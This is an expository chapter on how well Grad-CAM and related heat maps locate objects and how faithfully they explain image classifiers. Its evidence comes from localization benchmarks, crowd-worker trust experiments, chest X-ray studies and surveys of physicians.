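A heat map can locate an object even if nobody drew boxes or outlines for the network's training. Researchers often score maps by how well they cover the object. These scores are useful to people who want to find objects without that labeling, but they are a poor guide to how faithfully a map reflects what the network used to compute the class score.

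### From a heat map to a box

Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around the largest connected area above 15% of the map's maximum, as in the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM's variants. The ImageNet localization task requires the right class and a box whose intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

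The table gives the results for VGG-16 and for the version of it that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt with a pooled head. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Map | Localization error | Classification error | Wrong boxes among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 37.5% |
| CAM, pooled head | 57.20% | 33.40% | 35.7% |
| Pixel gradients, with colour segmentation | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44.2% |

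These figures are now of historical interest. Grad-CAM's error is lower here than in the earlier comparison of its variants because this test used ten crops of each image instead of one. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM comes from the classifier rather than the map, since CAM's boxes were wrong slightly less often when the class was right.

A box drawn around the region a map highlights can count as a localization error even when the map correctly shows what the classifier relied on. Suppose a dog fills a box of 100 × 100 pixels, but the classifier relied on its face, and the map highlights only the face, in a box of 40 × 40. The IoU is 1,600/10,000 = 0.16, which is too low for the box to count as correct.

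The pointing game, which Rebuffi and colleagues also used, avoids this problem because only the map's brightest point has to lie on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues extended it to a network's top five classes. They rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold, and counted correct rejections as hits. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. These scores combine locating objects with deciding whether they are present. In an image with only two of the five classes, rejecting all five would be correct for three and score 60% without locating anything.

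### Why a faithful map can overlap poorly

Suppose a train covers 30 cells of a map, and the classifier recognises it from 10 cells of track beside it. A faithful map marks only the track, so its intersection over union (IoU) with the train is 0. A map that wrongly marks both has an IoU of 30/40 = 0.75. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. People can't draw a correct map by hand for comparison, because they would already need to know which regions the network used.

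Their own measurements fit this argument. They compared maps with the object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. On their ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%, although of the two only HiResCAM is guaranteed to match the score at that layer. On the DenseNet-121 variant, the gap was only half a percentage point.

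Draelos and Carin add that the IoU of a faithful map can be used to judge the model, and they take the low values as a sign that both networks used some background. But a low IoU alone doesn't show this, because a map that covers a third of a dog and no background has an IoU of only 0.33.

Forty-two crowd workers also saw Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, without the methods' names, for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For each pair, five workers compared the size, shape and focus of the two maps. In 18 of the 20 classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. People can evidently find a map more convincing even when it is less faithful to the network.

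### Finding faults in a classifier

The best-known fault that people have found using Grad-CAM is a gender stereotype learned by an image classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues took the top 250 images for "doctor" and for "nurse" from a search engine and fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell them apart. The classifier did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair, and the classifier had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

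Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and trained the network again. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. In their examples, the bright areas of the maps moved from the face to a nurse's short sleeves, or to a doctor's white coat and stethoscope.

The first maps showed that the model relied on the face and hair, but not that it was using gender, since a face also shows age and expression. Selvaraju and colleagues inferred the stereotype from the maps together with the pattern of mistakes and the counts of men and women. The retraining supports their inference, because changing the gender balance improved accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the maps were needed, since sorting the mistakes by gender could have led to the same remedy. It is also unclear whether the 82% and 90% accuracies were measured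 on the same test images.

The validation images did not reveal the problem because they came from the same biased search. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, which keeps the measured accuracy high. A map can help here because it can show an odd region without unbiased test images.

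A map can't show a clue that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch in these misclassified images. Finding it required identifying the training images that had influenced the prediction most and mapping the regions that mattered in them.

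In the white-square experiment, even when Grad-CAM peaked on the empty corner, a viewer who didn't know about the square would have seen only a bright patch of background. Birchfield concludes that such tools can expose a shortcut only if someone knows to check for it.

Faults that affect few images are also easy to miss when people look at maps one at a time. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups the heat maps of a whole dataset by similarity and picks out unusual groups. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), it revealed that photographers' watermarks had influenced a horse detector. People still have to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a legitimate strategy.

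### Crowd workers and trust

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two crowd experiments, both with Guided Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 workers looked at pictures, each made for one of two objects in a photograph, and said which object each picture showed. The test used 90 image-class pairs, with nine answers for each picture.

| Picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
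| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map clearly helped, but workers were still wrong in nearly four cases out of ten with the best pictures. If they could choose only between the two objects, guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

In the second experiment, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, the less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive values favored VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

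Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the pictures help people trust the better network. But workers showed most of that preference with guided backpropagation alone, whose pictures hardly depend on what an ImageNet classifier has learned. The workers may have been responding to sharper pictures. AlexNet's first filters are larger and move across the image in steps of four pixels, which could make its pictures coarser regardless of its accuracy. The experiment had no pair in which the less accurate network produced the better-looking picture, so we can't tell whether the workers were responding to accuracy or sharpness.

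More recent studies still often measure trust by asking people to report it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification because of it. More trust is an improvement only when the classification is correct, and these ratings don't show whether the students could tell correct classifications from incorrect ones.

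A better test gives people a task with a correct answer. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, separates tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a tumour is present, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting which class it will choose. It cautions that results can differ between the two. A map might help a developer predict a network's behaviour without helping a doctor make a diagnosis.

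### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can mark where a finding is on a chest X-ray, and saliency maps can be compared with those marks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. The point that other radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

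The average does not show how much the results differed between findings. The DenseNet's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the training hospital, but located thickening of the lining around the lungs in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map can score well on it without being precise.

An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), had similar results. It tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three drew a second set to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes, or appeared in several places. For lung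 lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower.

Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the second group's for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (fluid-filled and collapsed lung). These often have no sharp edge, so the radiologists may have disagreed about where to outline them.

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localization may come from either the model or the map. Their main network was a DenseNet-121, which has a pooled head, so averaging the derivatives can't be the cause, but the coarse grid may be. In the DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained, the map has 10 × 10 cells. If the X-ray covers about 40 cm of the patient, each cell is 4 cm wide, which is larger than any lung nodule, since a nodule is by definition at most 3 cm.

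A coarse map can also contain the whole finding and still score badly. *SHAMSUL* (2023) shows a Grad-CAM region that covered the experts' outline but had an IoU of only 0.35. If the region contained the entire outline, it was nearly three times as large as the outline.

Radiologists' gaze is a less suitable reference for saliency maps than the regions they draw. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that Grad-CAM matched their gaze best when the maps for all findings were weighted equally, including findings that weren't in the image, possibly because radiologists have to check for everything. A map for one class shouldn't resemble a search for every abnormality.

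### Maps of wrong diagnoses

A hospital needs to know whether a particular prediction is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map can help with that. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, E is 1.5. A uniform map has an E of 1. The table compares findings that the network flagged correctly with those it flagged wrongly, giving the probability that a correct flag has a higher value than a wrong one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the decision threshold.

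| DenseNet-121 | Concentration of the map, E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Maps for false positives were usually as concentrated on the chest as maps for true positives. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence in the chest. Results for the vision transformer were close to chance at all three sites, including with two other explanation methods.

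Combining E with the network's confidence didn't help either. At the training hospital, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than others at the same confidence, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation reversed, and adding E lowered the detector's score by 0.023. The reversal probably has more to do with which findings the network flagged at each hospital than with any change in the maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

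E can't distinguish a map centred on the lesion from one centred on the wrong lung, since both lie in the chest. A radiologist might notice the difference, but Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists read the maps. For findings that the networks had missed, E did add some information at the new hospitals, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from those hospitals.

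*PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays at an average of 4.39 out of 5, and that 95% of the maps matched the expected region at least partly. The model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review can't show whether maps of wrong predictions would have scored lower.

Some failures don't appear in a map. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema), compared with 42.4% at the training hospital. It still ranked the X-rays well, but its threshold for detecting edema was wrong for the new hospital, and Grad-CAM doesn't use that threshold to compute a map.

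### Physicians who see the maps

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, 12% of whom specialised in radiology. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of chest X-rays, and a diagnosis with no explanation. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5.

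| | No explanation | Heat map | Bounding box | Bounding box and written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

Participants rated heat maps worse than no explanation on every question except completeness. Heat maps also led to the most false diagnoses, and across all the methods, half the participants trusted the AI when it was wrong. The ratings are more informative than the diagnoses, because each method had only one correct and one incorrect case, so a harder X-ray could explain the difference in false diagnoses.

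Readers can also reject a correct prediction after seeing its map. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that eight readers first judged benign. Two weeks later, they saw the AI's correct diagnosis and its heat map. Seven of the eight thought the map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This case was chosen as an example of disagreement, and the readers might have rejected the prediction without the map too.

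In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, so practice and memory could explain part of the gain. The maps may also have helped only by revealing the network's prediction, in which case showing the prediction alone would have worked as well.

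A study can separate the effect of a saliency map from the effect of the network's prediction by showing readers the prediction first. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists saw each X-ray with the prediction and then with a map. Of the 160 maps, ten were random and ten were drawn from expert outlines. If random maps change diagnoses as much as real ones do, the readers are not using the maps' content.

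Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not undo the harm from a systematically biased model. This is more direct evidence than a plausibility rating because it measures clinicians' decisions when the model is wrong.

### Where, but not which property

A map shows where the evidence for a class is, but not which property at that location provided it. Because the map sums over channels, evidence from long hair and evidence from make-up look the same on it.

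The problem is worse when nobody knows in advance what the evidence should look like. *Multimodal deep learning approach for frailty classification using electrocardiogram and chest X-ray* shows Grad-CAM maps that mark the lower chest and chest wall, with no consistent focus on one structure. The network might be using muscle, fat, rib shape or the way frail patients sit for an X-ray, and the maps are consistent with all of these.

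The radiologists surveyed for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) wanted scores and written reasoning in addition to heat maps. Text can name a property, but the classifier may have used a different one. Text also doesn't protect readers from a wrong diagnosis. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, a box combined with a report received the highest ratings, yet 32% of the diagnoses made with it were false and another 20% were partly false.

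To find out whether a property matters, one has to change it and keep the rest of the image the same. For the doctor and nurse classifier, one could edit a photograph to lengthen the person's hair, then compare the scores. If the nurse score rises, the network responds to hair length. It learned to do so because nearly all the nurses in the training images were women, which a map of a single photograph cannot show.
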